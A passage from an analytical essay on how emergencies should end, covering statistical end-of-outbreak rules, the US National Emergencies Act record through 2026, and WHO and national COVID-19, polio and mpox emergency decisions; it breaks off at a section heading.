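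Expected wait = (e^(λT) − 1)/λ

If a disease causes an average of one case every ten days, a rule that requires 42 days without a case will take about 657 days to meet, on average. The average wait rises to about 7,350 years for a 90-day rule applied to a network that has one incident a week.

| Average rate of incidents | Quiet days required | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| One every 10 days | 42 | 657 days |
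| One every 7 days | 90 | 7,350 years |
| One every 14 days | 90 | 24 years |
| One every 30 days | 90 | 19 months |

Real attacks often come in bursts, which makes long gaps more common and the true wait shorter, so these figures are not forecasts. But they do show how sensitive the rule is to the attack rate. Because the rate is in the exponent, halving it cuts the wait from several thousand years to 24.

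Missing an incident shortens the wait for a quiet period as much as preventing it would. If a monitoring team randomly misses half of the weekly incidents, the expected wait for 90 days without a detected incident falls from 7,350 years to 24, although the attackers are as active as before. If the team catches only a quarter, the wait is under two years. An agency can therefore prolong its emergency powers or bring the emergency to an end sooner by changing how hard it looks for incidents.

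A quiet period may occur by chance while the threat continues. If there is one case every ten days on average, a 42-day gap will eventually occur. Officials would then declare the emergency over, even though they should still expect the next case in about ten days. Treating an absence of AI incidents as proof of safety would risk the same mistake.

A quiet period can put an upper limit on the rate of incidents, which is more useful for a lasting threat than a claim that the threat has gone. Linton and colleagues explain the "rule of three", which veterinary officials can use when they test a sample of animals. If all N animals in a random sample are healthy, the officials can be 95 per cent confident that no more than 3/N of the population is infected. Similarly, after T days without an incident, one can be 95 per cent confident that the average rate is no higher than three incidents every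 T days. Ninety quiet days therefore support the claim that incidents arrive, on average, no more than once every 30 days.

### Rates, durations and separate levels

Health authorities already use rates for diseases they do not expect to eliminate. Under the rule that Djaafara and colleagues list for a 2016–2017 meningitis outbreak in Nigeria, the outbreak ended once weekly cases had stayed below an alert threshold for eight weeks. According to Linton and colleagues, the European Union considers a member state free of bovine tuberculosis when the share of infected animals has remained below 0.1 per cent for six consecutive years. Both rules require the rate to stay below a set level for a set period, and both allow some cases to continue. Officials likewise could not wait for the virus to disappear before ending the COVID-19 emergency.

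The duration matters because counts fluctuate. Suppose the engineers in the hospital group hit by ransomware can handle five serious network incidents a week. During a wave of attacks the group averages ten, and it wants to end the emergency when the number falls to five or fewer. If incidents arrive at random, about 7 per cent of weeks will have five or fewer even though the average is still ten. A rule that required only one such week would therefore end the emergency by mistake after about 15 weeks on average.

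Requiring eight good weeks in a row makes that mistake almost impossible while the average stays at ten. If the average falls to two, the group has an 87 per cent chance of passing at the first attempt. However, the emergency then continues for at least eight weeks after the attacks have subsided. When attacks come in bursts, long lulls are more likely, so a careful drafter would test the rule on past incident records before relying on the exact figures.

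If the same threshold both starts and ends an emergency, the emergency can switch on and off repeatedly. Suppose it starts in any week with more than five incidents and ends in any week with five or fewer. With an average of five incidents a week, its status would change about two dozen times a year. If each change affected who may disconnect a ward from the network, staff would soon lose track of who was in charge.

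Engineers prevent this with hysteresis, which means using separate levels for switching on and off. A thermostat might start the heating at 19 degrees and stop it at 21, so that small changes in temperature don't keep restarting the boiler. The hospital group could declare an emergency when a week has 12 or more incidents, and end it only after eight consecutive weeks with five or fewer. If incidents still averaged five a week, its status would change about twice in six years.

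Hysteresis also makes an emergency harder to end. At a steady seven incidents a week, an existing emergency would continue even though seven would not be enough to start one. A law can allow this and still follow the legal argument for requiring stronger evidence to extend an emergency than to declare it, though the two seem to conflict. It can set a lower level for ending an emergency than for declaring one, and require the government to prove, with current figures, that incidents remain above that lower level. If the government can't prove that, the powers lapse. The gap between the levels should be no wider than needed to keep the emergency from repeatedly starting and ending.

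Someone still has to choose the levels. The number of incidents that ordinary staff can handle, as in a capacity condition, is a firmer basis for the lower level than a recent average, which rises with the threat.

A low rate may also depend on the emergency measures. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* accounts for this by assuming that R returns to its earlier value once the measures stop. In the invented outbreak, if lifting the measures doubled R from 1 to 2, the chance of another case on day 28 could rise from 10 per cent to as much as 17. The paper also calculates the chance that current infections will not lead to sustained chains of transmission. This is more useful for a disease that will keep producing occasional cases, because a few cases need not restart the emergency.

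Epidemiologists can often use data from the first weeks of an outbreak to estimate R before the measures took effect. Network defenders have less evidence for such an estimate because attackers keep changing their methods.

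## The record of US national emergencies since 1976

Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976, every national emergency that a president declares ends after one year unless the president renews it. This sunset clause has not stopped emergencies from lasting for decades. By late June 2026 presidents had declared 91 such emergencies, and 53 were probably still in force, the oldest of them declared in 1979.

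### How an emergency starts and stops

The president declares a national emergency by executive order or proclamation, but the declaration does not grant any particular power by itself. Under the Act (50 U.S.C. § 1631), the president must name the statutes he intends to use, either in the declaration or in a later order. Presidents usually choose the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which lets them freeze property and ban transactions to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. Many other statutes are less demanding. In *One Emergency After Another*, an opinion piece for the legal site Lawfare, Diamond (2026) counts nearly 100 emergency provisions with no meaningful condition except the declaration itself.

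Under the National Emergencies Act, the president must report to Congress on what each national emergency has cost in each six-month period. Twice a year, each house must "meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency. The Act doesn't require the house to hold the vote, and it sets no penalty for skipping the meeting. With 53 emergencies in force, each house would have to conduct 106 of these reviews a year.

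Under the sunset clause, section 1622(d), an emergency ends on the anniversary of its declaration unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and sends it to Congress. The president must state in the notice that the emergency will continue, but need not offer any evidence. On 24 March 2026 Trump issued four of these notices, for the emergencies over foreign cyber attacks, South Sudan, Russia and the trade deficit.

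Some notices give a reason. In September 2024 Biden renewed the emergency declared after the attacks of 11 September 2001 "because the terrorist threat continues", according to the text reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*. That reason would be true in any year when someone was planning an attack, and it sets no level of threat at which the emergency would end.

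Under the 1976 Act as first passed, a simple majority of each house could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that such legislative vetoes were unconstitutional. Two years later Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so 34 senators who side with the president can keep an emergency going.

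A majority can still bring the question to a vote quickly. A committee has 15 days to report a resolution, the full house must vote within three more, and the other house then follows the same timetable, unless either house votes otherwise. In 2019 both houses used this procedure to pass a resolution to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the southern border, with 59 of the 100 senators in favor. Passage by both houses would have ended the emergency under the Act as first written, but Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House of Representatives fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

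Congress has ended a national emergency only once. On 10 April 2023 Biden signed a joint resolution that ended the COVID-19 national emergency, though not the separate public health emergency. His administration had already announced that it would let the national emergency end in May, so the resolution ended it a month sooner. Congress has never ended an emergency that a president was determined to keep.

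Courts rarely end emergencies. Diamond notes that judges often treat the existence of an emergency as a political question and leave it to the elected branches. They are more willing to decide whether a particular measure goes beyond the statute behind it, though striking down a measure does not end the emergency. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's cancellation of more than $400 billion in student loans on that ground, and did the same with Trump's global tariffs in February 2026.

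### Counting the emergencies

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, keeps a running list called *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, which gives the date, title and status of every emergency under the Act. Its entries up to late June 2026 are grouped below.

| Status in late June 2026 | Emergencies |
|---|---|
| A president ended it | 32 |
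| It lapsed without a renewal | 5 |
| Congress ended it | 1 |
| In force, with a recorded renewal or less than a year old | 47 |
| Probably in force, but with no recorded renewal | 6 |

Of the 53 emergencies in the last two rows, 24 were more than ten years old and 12 were more than twenty. Only one, the Iranian emergency of 1979, was more than forty. Twenty of the 53 had anniversaries between July and November 2026, so the number in force may have changed since June. Trump also declared at least one new emergency in that period, over the electricity grid.

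Published totals differ because some cases are hard to count. The Brennan Center at first left out George W. Bush's 2005 declaration after Hurricane Katrina, which did not mention the Act. It later included it because Bush had used a power available only in national emergencies and cited the Act when he revoked the declaration. Trump's border proclamation of January 2025 appears on the list twice, once as a new emergency and once as the reinstatement of the 2019 one. A cybersecurity order from the same month has its own entry but is also listed as an amendment to the 2015 cyber emergency.

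The six emergencies without a recorded renewal are harder to classify. Their first anniversaries have passed, so they should have ended under section 1622(d) if no renewal notice exists. Four of them concern drug cartels and the tariffs that Trump imposed on Canada, Mexico and China in February 2025. The title of the notice that renewed the border emergency in January 2026 uses the plural "emergencies", so the notice may have covered one or more of these as well. Between 47 and 54 emergencies were in force, depending on how one counts the doubtful entries.

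Diamond instead counts executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" and do not rely on IEEPA, whether or not they declare a new emergency. By this measure, Trump issued about as many in the first year of his second term as any other president this century issued in four or eight years. A word search is a crude way to count uses of a power. Diamond thinks the figure is too low because it leaves out actions by federal agencies, but it could also include orders that mention an emergency only in passing. It measures how often presidents use emergency powers, while the Brennan Center's list is better evidence of how long the declarations last.

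### How emergencies end

Half of the 32 emergencies that presidents ended had lasted less than about four and a half years. This figure makes the system seem to work better than it does, because many of the endings were partly administrative. In 1994, for instance, Clinton ended three emergencies over the spread of weapons, replacing each with a new one. The last replacement, from November 1994, remains in force. Presidents ended at least ten of the 32 in orders that also declared, amended or expanded a related emergency.

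Others ended because the situation had changed. The first President Bush lifted the Nicaraguan emergency in March 1990, weeks after the government it was aimed at had lost an election. South Africa is a more useful example for anyone drafting an end condition. Reagan declared that emergency in 1985, and the following year Congress passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which listed what South Africa had to do before the Act's sanctions would end, including freeing Nelson Mandela, lifting the ban on opposition parties and repealing two of the main apartheid laws. In July 1991 Bush found that the government had met these conditions, and he ended the emergency in the order that implemented them. It was much easier to check whether Mandela was free than whether South Africa had truly changed.

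In recent years, emergencies have more often ended because a new president took office. On 15 January 2021, Trump renewed the border emergency for another year. Biden ended it five days later, on his first day as president, and Trump declared it again on his first day back in 2025. Biden renewed an emergency over violence in the West Bank on 14 January 2025, and Trump ended it on 20 January. Trump declared an emergency over the International Criminal Court in June 2020, Biden ended it in April 2021, and Trump declared a new one in February 2025.

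Nine emergencies ended between January 2021 and June 2026. In five of them, a new president ended an emergency declared by his immediate predecessor, or let it lapse, within a year of taking office. The threats are unlikely to have risen and fallen with elections. Whether an emergency ends therefore seems to depend mainly on who is president, and little on the expiry date or how serious the threat still is, even if voters elect presidents to make that judgment.

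Only five emergencies have ended through the sunset clause. The best known is the one Obama declared in October 2009 over the H1N1 influenza pandemic. Nobody renewed or revoked it, so it should have expired a year later. The Brennan Center says only that it "does not appear" to have been continued or terminated, because an automatic ending produces no document. The lack of a document did no harm because the pandemic had passed its peak. If people had still been acting under the emergency powers, they would have had to notice for themselves that the legal basis was gone.

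A lapse can also be a mistake that the president soon corrects. In June 2000 Clinton declared an emergency to protect Russian property connected with uranium from dismantled nuclear weapons. On 25 June 2012, four days after that emergency's anniversary, Obama declared a new one with the same practical effect. The timing suggests officials missed the deadline, although the Brennan Center dates the expiry to 2013.

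The Brennan Center also records a lapse that probably never happened. According to its list, the Iranian emergency of March 1995 "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, because Obama had renewed it for a year on 13 January 2017 and Trump did not renew it again until 12 March 2018. But under section 1622(d), the renewal deadline depends on the anniversary of the declaration, 15 March, not the date of the previous notice. Obama's notice came about two months before the 2017 anniversary and Trump's three days before the 2018 one, so both fell within the 90-day window. As long as Trump's notice also appeared in the Federal Register by 15 March, the emergency continued without a break.

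### Emergencies that outlast their measures

Carter declared the first emergency under the Act on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the US embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981. Presidents must have renewed the emergency at 46 successive anniversaries for it to last until 2026. The most recent recorded notice, of 5 November 2025, extended it to 14 November 2026. By 2025 the emergency had become the legal basis for a long dispute with the Iranian government.

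The national emergency over Iraq has outlasted the main protections it was declared to support. George W. Bush declared it in May 2003 to protect Iraq's development fund and other Iraqi property, and extended it that August. Obama ended the main protections in May 2014 but left the emergency in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. It was probably kept because other sanctions orders relied on the same declaration, and ending it would have removed their legal basis.

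In August 2001, President Bush declared an emergency under IEEPA to keep export-control regulations in force after the Export Administration Act expired. It was the sixth emergency since 1983 titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations". Congress could have ended the lapse at any time by legislating. It passed a new export-control law in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the emergency.

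The tariff emergency continued after a defeat in the Supreme Court. In April 2025 Trump declared an emergency over "large and persistent" trade deficits and imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world. On 20 February 2026, after the Court's ruling, he issued an order ending certain tariff actions. On 24 March he renewed the emergency for another year. He could do so because the Act lets a president continue an emergency without using any powers under it. Calling the deficits "persistent" also implied that they were not expected to end soon.

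Trump has added measures under the national energy emergency he declared in January 2025. Diamond, who works for an environmental law organisation, regards the emergency as a pretext. He points out that the administration claimed the country was short of energy while it obstructed wind projects, and that Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. In April, Trump used it for five more decisions under the Defense Production Act, which lets him direct investment to domestic industry. The conflict in Iran had disrupted energy markets by then, so the claim of a shortage may have been stronger than when he first made it. The National Emergencies Act provides no occasion for anyone to test that claim.

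The emergency over the electricity grid ended on time, although officials still thought the threat was serious. Trump declared it on 1 May 2020 because foreign equipment might let an attacker sabotage the network. Biden suspended the order for 90 days in January 2021. The Department of Energy's *Securing the United States Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2021) explains that officials then revoked the only ban issued under the order, to give companies a stable policy before the emergency expired on 1 May. The department's *Securing Critical Electric Infrastructure* addresses why officials revoked the ban when they had called the threat severe. The department again cited stability, and it asked the industry for advice on a longer-term strategy.

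On 26 August 2026 Trump declared the emergency again. In the order, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Federal Register, 2026), he wrote that the threat had become "even more acute" as data centres, AI and manufacturing made the country more dependent on electricity. The National Law Review's *Grid Security Redux* explains that the new powers are broader: the 2020 order covered only new transactions, but the energy secretary can now also set conditions on installed equipment or require its removal. The order sets deadlines for writing rules and revising government purchasing, but no condition for ending the emergency.

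### What the long durations mean

Emergencies have been lasting longer. The table groups the Brennan Center's entries by declaration date and omits those too recent to have lasted ten years.

| Declared | Emergencies | Lasted ten years or more | In force in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1989 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1990–1999 | 20 | 9 | 5 |
| 2000–2009 | 17 | 14 | 9 |
| 2010–June 2016 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

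Of the 28 emergencies declared before 2000, 11 lasted at least ten years, compared with 23 of the 28 declared from 2000 to mid-2016. The administrative replacements of 1994 shortened some of the earlier emergencies, but too few to account for the difference. A change in the type of sanctions may explain more of it. Many of the later emergencies freeze the property of named people rather than cutting off trade with a whole country, so they cost American businesses less and fewer people lobby to end them.

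Most of the entries are sanctions programmes, so their duration does not mean that presidents have kept the country under emergency rule for all this time. Many of these programmes may have been meant to last. If a government wants to keep a dictator's money frozen until he leaves office, the sanctions should remain in place until then. IEEPA requires an emergency declaration for such sanctions, but the declaration changes nothing in daily life for most Americans. The emergencies that Scheppele and Johnson described, in which governments detained people or closed places of worship, were far more intrusive.

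The list marks only seven emergencies as not involving IEEPA. Four of them have ended: Hurricane Katrina, H1N1, COVID-19 and the 2019 border emergency. The Katrina emergency ended after eight weeks, long before the rebuilding was finished. The other three, which cover the September 11 attacks and the movement of ships connected with Cuba and Russia, are still in force. The marking seems incomplete, because Diamond also treats the border and energy emergencies of 2025 as resting on other powers. If those two are added, five of the nine remain in force, compared with 48 of the other 82. Those proportions are almost the same, and nine cases are too few to show whether domestic emergencies end sooner.

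The list also does not show how dangerous each threat was, which powers officials used in a given year, or what would have happened if an emergency had ended earlier. During a twenty-year emergency, officials might have used a necessary power constantly or hardly used any power at all. The six-monthly reports to Congress cover only spending, so they are a poor measure of how often officials used powers such as freezing bank accounts, which costs the government very little.

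### Making Congress approve

An emergency now continues if the president signs a notice and Congress does nothing. Reformers want to change this. Under two proposed laws, the ARTICLE ONE Act and the REPUBLIC Act, the president could still declare an emergency immediately, but it would expire after 30 days unless both houses voted to approve it. This would largely restore the power Congress lost after *Chadha*, because a president can veto a resolution ending an emergency but cannot use a veto to extend one that Congress has not approved.

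The 2019 border emergency would probably have failed a requirement for congressional approval, since majorities in both houses voted against it. An emergency declared for a real disaster would be more likely to pass. But approval could become routine, as Johnson found with Israel's extensions, and a president whose party controls both houses might get it without much scrutiny.

The strongest practical objection concerns sanctions. If an emergency expired because Congress was busy or deadlocked, the owner of a frozen account might need only a few hours to move the money abroad, and a vote the following week could not bring it back. Foreign governments would also have less reason to negotiate if they thought sanctions might soon lapse. And if each renewal needed a vote, Congress would have had to hold more than fifty in a year, most of them on subjects that few members follow.

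A bill could exempt emergencies that rely only on IEEPA. On the count above, that would have left Congress five of the 53 to consider, a manageable number. But it would also have exempted the trade emergency of April 2025, one of the most disputed. The Supreme Court has since ruled that IEEPA does not authorize the tariffs imposed under that emergency, although a future president could find another contested use for the law. A narrower exemption would cover only freezing property and banning dealings with named foreign people or governments.

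Congress could also move the oldest sanctions into ordinary law, as the Miller Center essay suggested for powers that a president needs all the time. For the 24 emergencies that have lasted more than ten years, this would keep the sanctions in force more reliably than an annual notice that officials might forget to publish. Congress could attach conditions for lifting each set of sanctions, as it did for South Africa in 1986.

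These reforms are unlikely soon. Diamond writes that reform efforts "fizzled out" after Trump's first term, and he expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers. Reformers would then need two-thirds of both houses, the same majority they now need to end a single emergency.

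## Case histories of pandemic emergencies

A US president can renew a national emergency every year without presenting any evidence. WHO convenes experts at least every three months while a global health emergency lasts, yet the polio emergency has continued since 2014. The experts have no numerical threshold for ending an emergency. National governments did use such thresholds during the COVID-19 pandemic, and some changed what they counted while the virus was still spreading.

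### How WHO declares and ends a global emergency

A public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) is WHO's formal alert about an international health threat. Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers almost every country, WHO can declare one only if an event is extraordinary, endangers other countries through international spread, and may require a coordinated international response.

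WHO's Director-General decides whether an event meets these criteria. He consults a committee of outside experts first but can reject its advice. In June 2022, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus agreed with the committee that mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, was not yet a PHEIC, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee*. A month later the members could not agree, and he declared an emergency anyway.

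A PHEIC gives no government new legal powers. It allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations on matters such as vaccination, travel and surveillance, but countries are free to ignore them. According to WHO's *First meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2024), these recommendations expire automatically after three months, so the committee has to meet at least that often. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date and continues until the Director-General decides it has ended.

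The International Health Regulations set no number of cases, deaths or affected countries for ending an emergency. In practice, the emergency committee asks whether the event still meets the three criteria for declaring one. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* notes that amendments that took effect on 19 September 2025 created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The amendments did not add a numerical threshold for ending either level.

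It is sometimes obvious that an emergency is not over. Tedros kept the Ebola PHEIC in force in November 2026, when the Congolese outbreak had caused more than 11,300 cases and 5,500 deaths and was adding 400 to 500 infections a week, according to Anews' *WHO says Ebola outbreak in DR Congo remains public health emergency* (2026). The decision is much harder when the numbers have fallen but the disease is going to stay.

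### COVID-19 becomes an expected disease

WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020. WHO's *Statement on the fourteenth meeting of the International Health Regulations* (2023) reports that Director-General Tedros kept the emergency in force three years later, although he acknowledged the emergency committee's view that the pandemic was probably at a transition point. The committee met again on 4 May 2023 and advised him to end the emergency, which he did the next day.

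The committee pointed to falling deaths, fewer patients in hospitals and intensive care, and high immunity. By then 82 per cent of adults over 60 worldwide had completed their first course of vaccine, and the variants in circulation did not seem to cause more severe illness than earlier ones. WHO still assessed the global risk as high. According to *WHO ends COVID-19 public health emergency*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, Tedros said that COVID-19 had killed someone every three minutes in the previous week, counting only known deaths. That is about 3,400 deaths a week.

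The committee gave a clear answer on only the first of the three criteria. It said the virus would keep circulating and evolving but was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event". It did not claim that the virus had stopped crossing borders. By this reasoning, a threat can stop being an emergency just because it has lasted long enough for people to expect it.

The fall in severe illness, as well as familiarity with the virus, must have mattered a great deal in the decision to end the emergency. By mid-2021 nobody was surprised that the virus was circulating, but WHO kept the emergency going because far more people were dying then. The committee never specified how low weekly deaths had to fall, so anyone who disagreed with the decision had no figure to dispute.

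Tedros told the committee that countries were reporting much less surveillance data to WHO. Deaths and intensive care admissions are harder to miss than mild infections, so the decline in both was probably real, but its exact size was uncertain.

The committee asked in advance what would stop working if the emergency ended. Many countries were using vaccines and tests that WHO had approved through its emergency listing procedure. WHO's staff replied that this procedure could continue without a PHEIC, and that regulators had already licensed most COVID-19 treatments for other diseases. These answers removed a reason to delay ending the emergency. The US emergency over Iraq, by contrast, probably remains in force because other sanctions depend on it.

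Tedros issued a last set of temporary recommendations and planned long-term standing recommendations, which do not require an emergency. Under several of the temporary ones, countries would move work into ordinary programmes, such as by giving COVID-19 vaccines alongside routine ones and monitoring the virus together with influenza. WHO ended the emergency and then asked countries to build the ordinary capacity that would replace it, whereas a capacity condition would require that capacity first.

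### Polio and the goal of eradication

According to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative's *Public Health Emergency Status*, polio has been a public health emergency of international concern since 5 May 2014, when WHO asked its emergency committee to reassess the situation every three months. The committee held its 46th meeting on 30 September 2026. In November, TravelHealthPro's *Polio*, a British travel health advice page, still treated the emergency as current.

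Polio paralyses a tiny number of people compared with the toll of COVID-19. At its 45th meeting, the committee reviewed figures showing four cases of wild polio that year, three in Afghanistan and one in Pakistan, the only two countries where the wild virus is endemic. It still voted unanimously to continue the emergency, warning that falling numbers did not prove that vaccination campaigns were good enough to eradicate the disease (Daily Pakistan, *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat*, 2026).

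That caution was justified. On 1 December, IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026) put the year's total for Pakistan alone at 11. Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so even a few cases imply hundreds or thousands of infections. Laboratories therefore also test sewage, and 57 samples in Pakistan had already tested positive when the committee decided. Vaccinators could not reach about 250,000 children in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, mainly because of insecurity.

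The committee generally counts a country as no longer infected after it has gone 12 months without detecting the virus, plus a month for testing and reporting. The country then stays under monitoring for another 12 months. The committee has no similar rule for ending the emergency as a whole, which in effect continues until the world eradicates the virus.

An emergency that lasts until its goal is met will last longer each time the work falls behind, and officials have repeatedly moved the target date for eradicating wild polio. WHO's *Statement of the thirty-fourth Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2023) gives the aim in January 2023 as eradication by the end of that year. WHO's *Statement of the Thirty-ninth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2024) gives 2026 as the target for interrupting transmission and certifying eradication, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting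 of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee*, from October 2025, gives 2027. By May 2026 officials hoped to interrupt transmission that year and certify eradication afterwards.

The temporary recommendations have also continued past a limit in the Regulations. Under Article 15, they may not extend beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration, which for polio met in May 2015. WHO might argue that each finding that the emergency continues counts as a new declaration, but under that reading the limit would have no effect.

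The committee could have ended the polio emergency years ago if it had asked whether the disease was still unexpected, as it did for COVID-19. The two decisions make sense only because the goals differ. Nobody was trying to eradicate COVID-19 in 2023, so officials could accept continued spread and focus on how much harm it did. Eradication campaigns have spent decades confining polio to a few areas, and infected travellers could undo that work. This risk is a good reason to keep up vaccination and surveillance, but a weaker reason to call the situation an emergency for twelve years, because people may stop taking an alert seriously if it never ends.

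### Mpox, declared and ended twice

The first mpox emergency lasted from 23 July 2022 to 11 May 2023. The committee recommended ending it because reported cases had fallen steadily and the illness had not become more severe. Its members admitted that they did not know exactly how the virus spread in some countries, that some data were poor, and that some places still lacked effective countermeasures, according to PAHO's *WHO declares end of mpox emergency, calls for sustained efforts* (2023).

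WHO phased out its mpox response. According to WHO's *IHR Review Committee regarding Standing Recommendations for mpox* (2023), the temporary recommendations stayed valid until 10 August 2023, three months after the emergency ended, while a different committee prepared standing recommendations. Even so, WHO declared a second mpox emergency on 14 August 2024.

The second mpox emergency doesn't show that ending the first was a mistake, because the two involved different strains. The 2022 outbreak was of clade 2, which had spread to many countries outside Africa. The second emergency concerned a newer form of clade 1, with most cases in Burundi, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A decline in one strain was weak evidence about the other. However, the gaps the committee had admitted in 2023 were most serious in African countries where the disease was already endemic, and people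 could easily take the end of an "mpox" emergency as a judgement on every strain.

WHO ended the second mpox emergency on 5 September 2025. According to PBS's *WHO chief says mpox outbreak in Africa is no longer a global health emergency*, Tedros cited sustained declines in cases and better public health measures, and the committee's chair stressed that many countries had become better at diagnosing the disease. Better diagnosis makes a decline more convincing, because testing more people should reveal more cases if the true number hasn't changed. In this respect the evidence was stronger than for COVID-19, where reporting had deteriorated.

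A day before WHO ended its mpox emergency, Africa CDC extended its own because it thought the downward trends were not yet stable enough, according to CIDRAP's *WHO winds down mpox public health emergency*. The two decisions don't necessarily conflict, because an outbreak can remain a crisis for a continent after the danger to the rest of the world has fallen. But neither body had specified in advance how far cases must fall or for how long, so nobody could check whether they disagreed about the facts or only about how much risk to accept.

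### Denmark's test of disruption

Denmark ended COVID-19's special legal status near the peak of its largest wave of infections. Under its Epidemic Act of 2021, the government can use its broadest powers only against a "socially critical" disease, one whose spread seriously disrupts, or risks disrupting, important functions of society. The health minister removed COVID-19 from this category on 1 February 2022, when officials were recording more than 40,000 infections a day in a country of fewer than six million people.

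Case numbers had stopped predicting how full Denmark's intensive care wards would be. About 60 per cent of the population had received a third vaccine dose, the Omicron variant caused less severe illness than its predecessor, and only a few dozen COVID-19 patients were in intensive care. The Danish test is close to a capacity condition because it is based on the disease's effect on hospitals and other essential services, not on how many people have it.

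Denmark removed COVID-19's emergency status in September 2021, when it was recording a few hundred cases a day, and restored it that November as infections and hospital admissions rose. It later removed the status again when infections were far higher than they had been in November, which would make no sense under a rule based on cases. COVID-19 stayed in the lower legal category of generally dangerous diseases, so the authorities kept some powers over it.

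The Danish test still depends on judgement. "Serious disruption" has no numerical threshold, and deciding whether a disease "risks doing so" requires a forecast. Infections matter too, because even a mild illness can disrupt a hospital if it keeps enough nurses at home. The number of hospital patients with a positive test kept rising for some weeks after the February decision, although many had come in for other reasons. The hospitals coped, so the forecast proved reasonable, but a more severe variant could have made the same decision look reckless.

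### When case counts stop measuring harm

A case count is useful for deciding when to end an emergency only while it stays roughly proportional to the harm that officials want to prevent. That proportion can change if a smaller share of infected people become seriously ill, for example after vaccination, or if officials detect a larger or smaller share of infections.

Suppose a town has 1,000 infections in a week. Laboratories detect half of them, so the town reports 500 cases. Five per cent of infected people need a hospital bed, so the hospital admits 50 patients. If vaccination then cuts that share to 1 per cent, 500 reported cases will mean only 10 admissions. A restriction that applies at 500 reported cases will then take effect at a fifth of the harm it was designed for.

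Suppose people then start testing themselves at home without reporting the results, so officials detect only a quarter of infections. The same 500 reported cases now represent 2,000 infections and 20 admissions. Without any change in the law, the threshold has become twice as permissive as it was just after vaccination.

Germany's Infection Protection Act already set thresholds of 35 and 50 new cases per 100,000 people in seven days. In April 2021 parliament added an "emergency brake" of closures and night-time curfews. It applied automatically in any district that stayed above 100 for three days and lapsed after five working days below that level. This was a termination trigger, since no official had to decide that the restrictions were over. The brake itself expired at the end of June.

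In September 2021 Germany made hospital admissions its main criterion for COVID-19 restrictions. Federal and state leaders agreed in November to tighten the rules in steps, at three, six and nine COVID-19 admissions per 100,000 people in seven days. A week later, on 25 November, the country's legal "epidemic situation of national significance" expired. Reported cases were above 400 per 100,000, the highest level until then and more than eight times the old threshold of 50. Some restrictions continued under narrower powers that parliament had passed to replace the emergency status.

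The new measure was also flawed, because hospitals' reports arrived late. The first figure published for any week was usually too low, and officials later revised it upwards. A rule that relies on the first figure will impose restrictions too late when the figures are rising, and may lift them too early if the delays get worse.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) made a similar change on 25 February 2022. Its old map rated a county's transmission as high if the county had at least 100 new cases per 100,000 people in a week, or if at least 10 per cent of tests were positive. The new "community levels" combined cases with hospital admissions and the share of beds that COVID-19 patients occupied. The share of counties rated high was about 95 per cent on the old map and about 37 per cent on the new one.

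A county with 150 new cases per 100,000 people, five admissions per 100,000 and COVID-19 patients in 4 per cent of its beds was rated high on CDC's old map and low on the new one. CDC had recommended indoor masks for everyone in counties with substantial or high transmission, but now did so only at the high community level. Residents of this county therefore no longer needed to wear masks under the guidance, although the virus had not changed overnight.

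### Correcting the indicator or moving the goal

Officials had good grounds for replacing case counts. Vaccines and earlier infections had weakened the link between cases and severe illness, and many Americans were using home tests whose results never reached CDC. A map that rates almost every county high also does little to help local officials decide where to send staff or supplies. By this reasoning, keeping the old thresholds would have made the rules stricter than intended.

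Critics could reply that the old figures measured something people still cared about. For someone with a weak immune system, the danger of a crowded shop depends on how many people in it are infectious, not on whether the local hospital has free beds. Admissions also rise after infections do, so they give a later warning. The changes came when many people were tired of restrictions and several US states had already announced that they would drop mask rules. Officials might have been less keen to replace the old indicator if it had been about to let them relax the rules.

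Germany's decision to replace its threshold of 50 can be read both as correcting an error and as changing the goal. When the government introduced the threshold in 2020, it explained that local health offices could no longer trace every patient's contacts above that level. The threshold was therefore based on the capacity for contact tracing, not hospital capacity. By late 2021 it was a poor guide to pressure on hospitals, so replacing it corrected an error for anyone who had been using it that way. But Germany was also no longer trying to follow every chain of infection, which was a change of goal, and perhaps a sensible one.

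CDC's change is open to a similar criticism, because its new map measured mainly the burden on hospitals, while the old one measured transmission. The number of high-risk counties dropped so sharply partly because of when CDC made the switch. Cases were falling quickly in February 2022, so many counties would probably have left the old high level within weeks anyway. CDC did keep the old transmission levels for hospitals and care homes, where the chance of meeting an infectious person mattered most.

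One way to tell a correction from a change of goal is to work out how much harm the old threshold allowed when officials chose it. In the invented town, 500 cases originally meant 50 admissions. A new limit of 50 admissions keeps the goal and changes only the measurement. A limit of 100 would accept twice as much harm, and officials should have to defend that openly. They can also publish both indicators for a few months to show what difference the change makes. A law could require both steps whenever an agency replaces the figure that ends an emergency.

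### What outlived the US public health emergency

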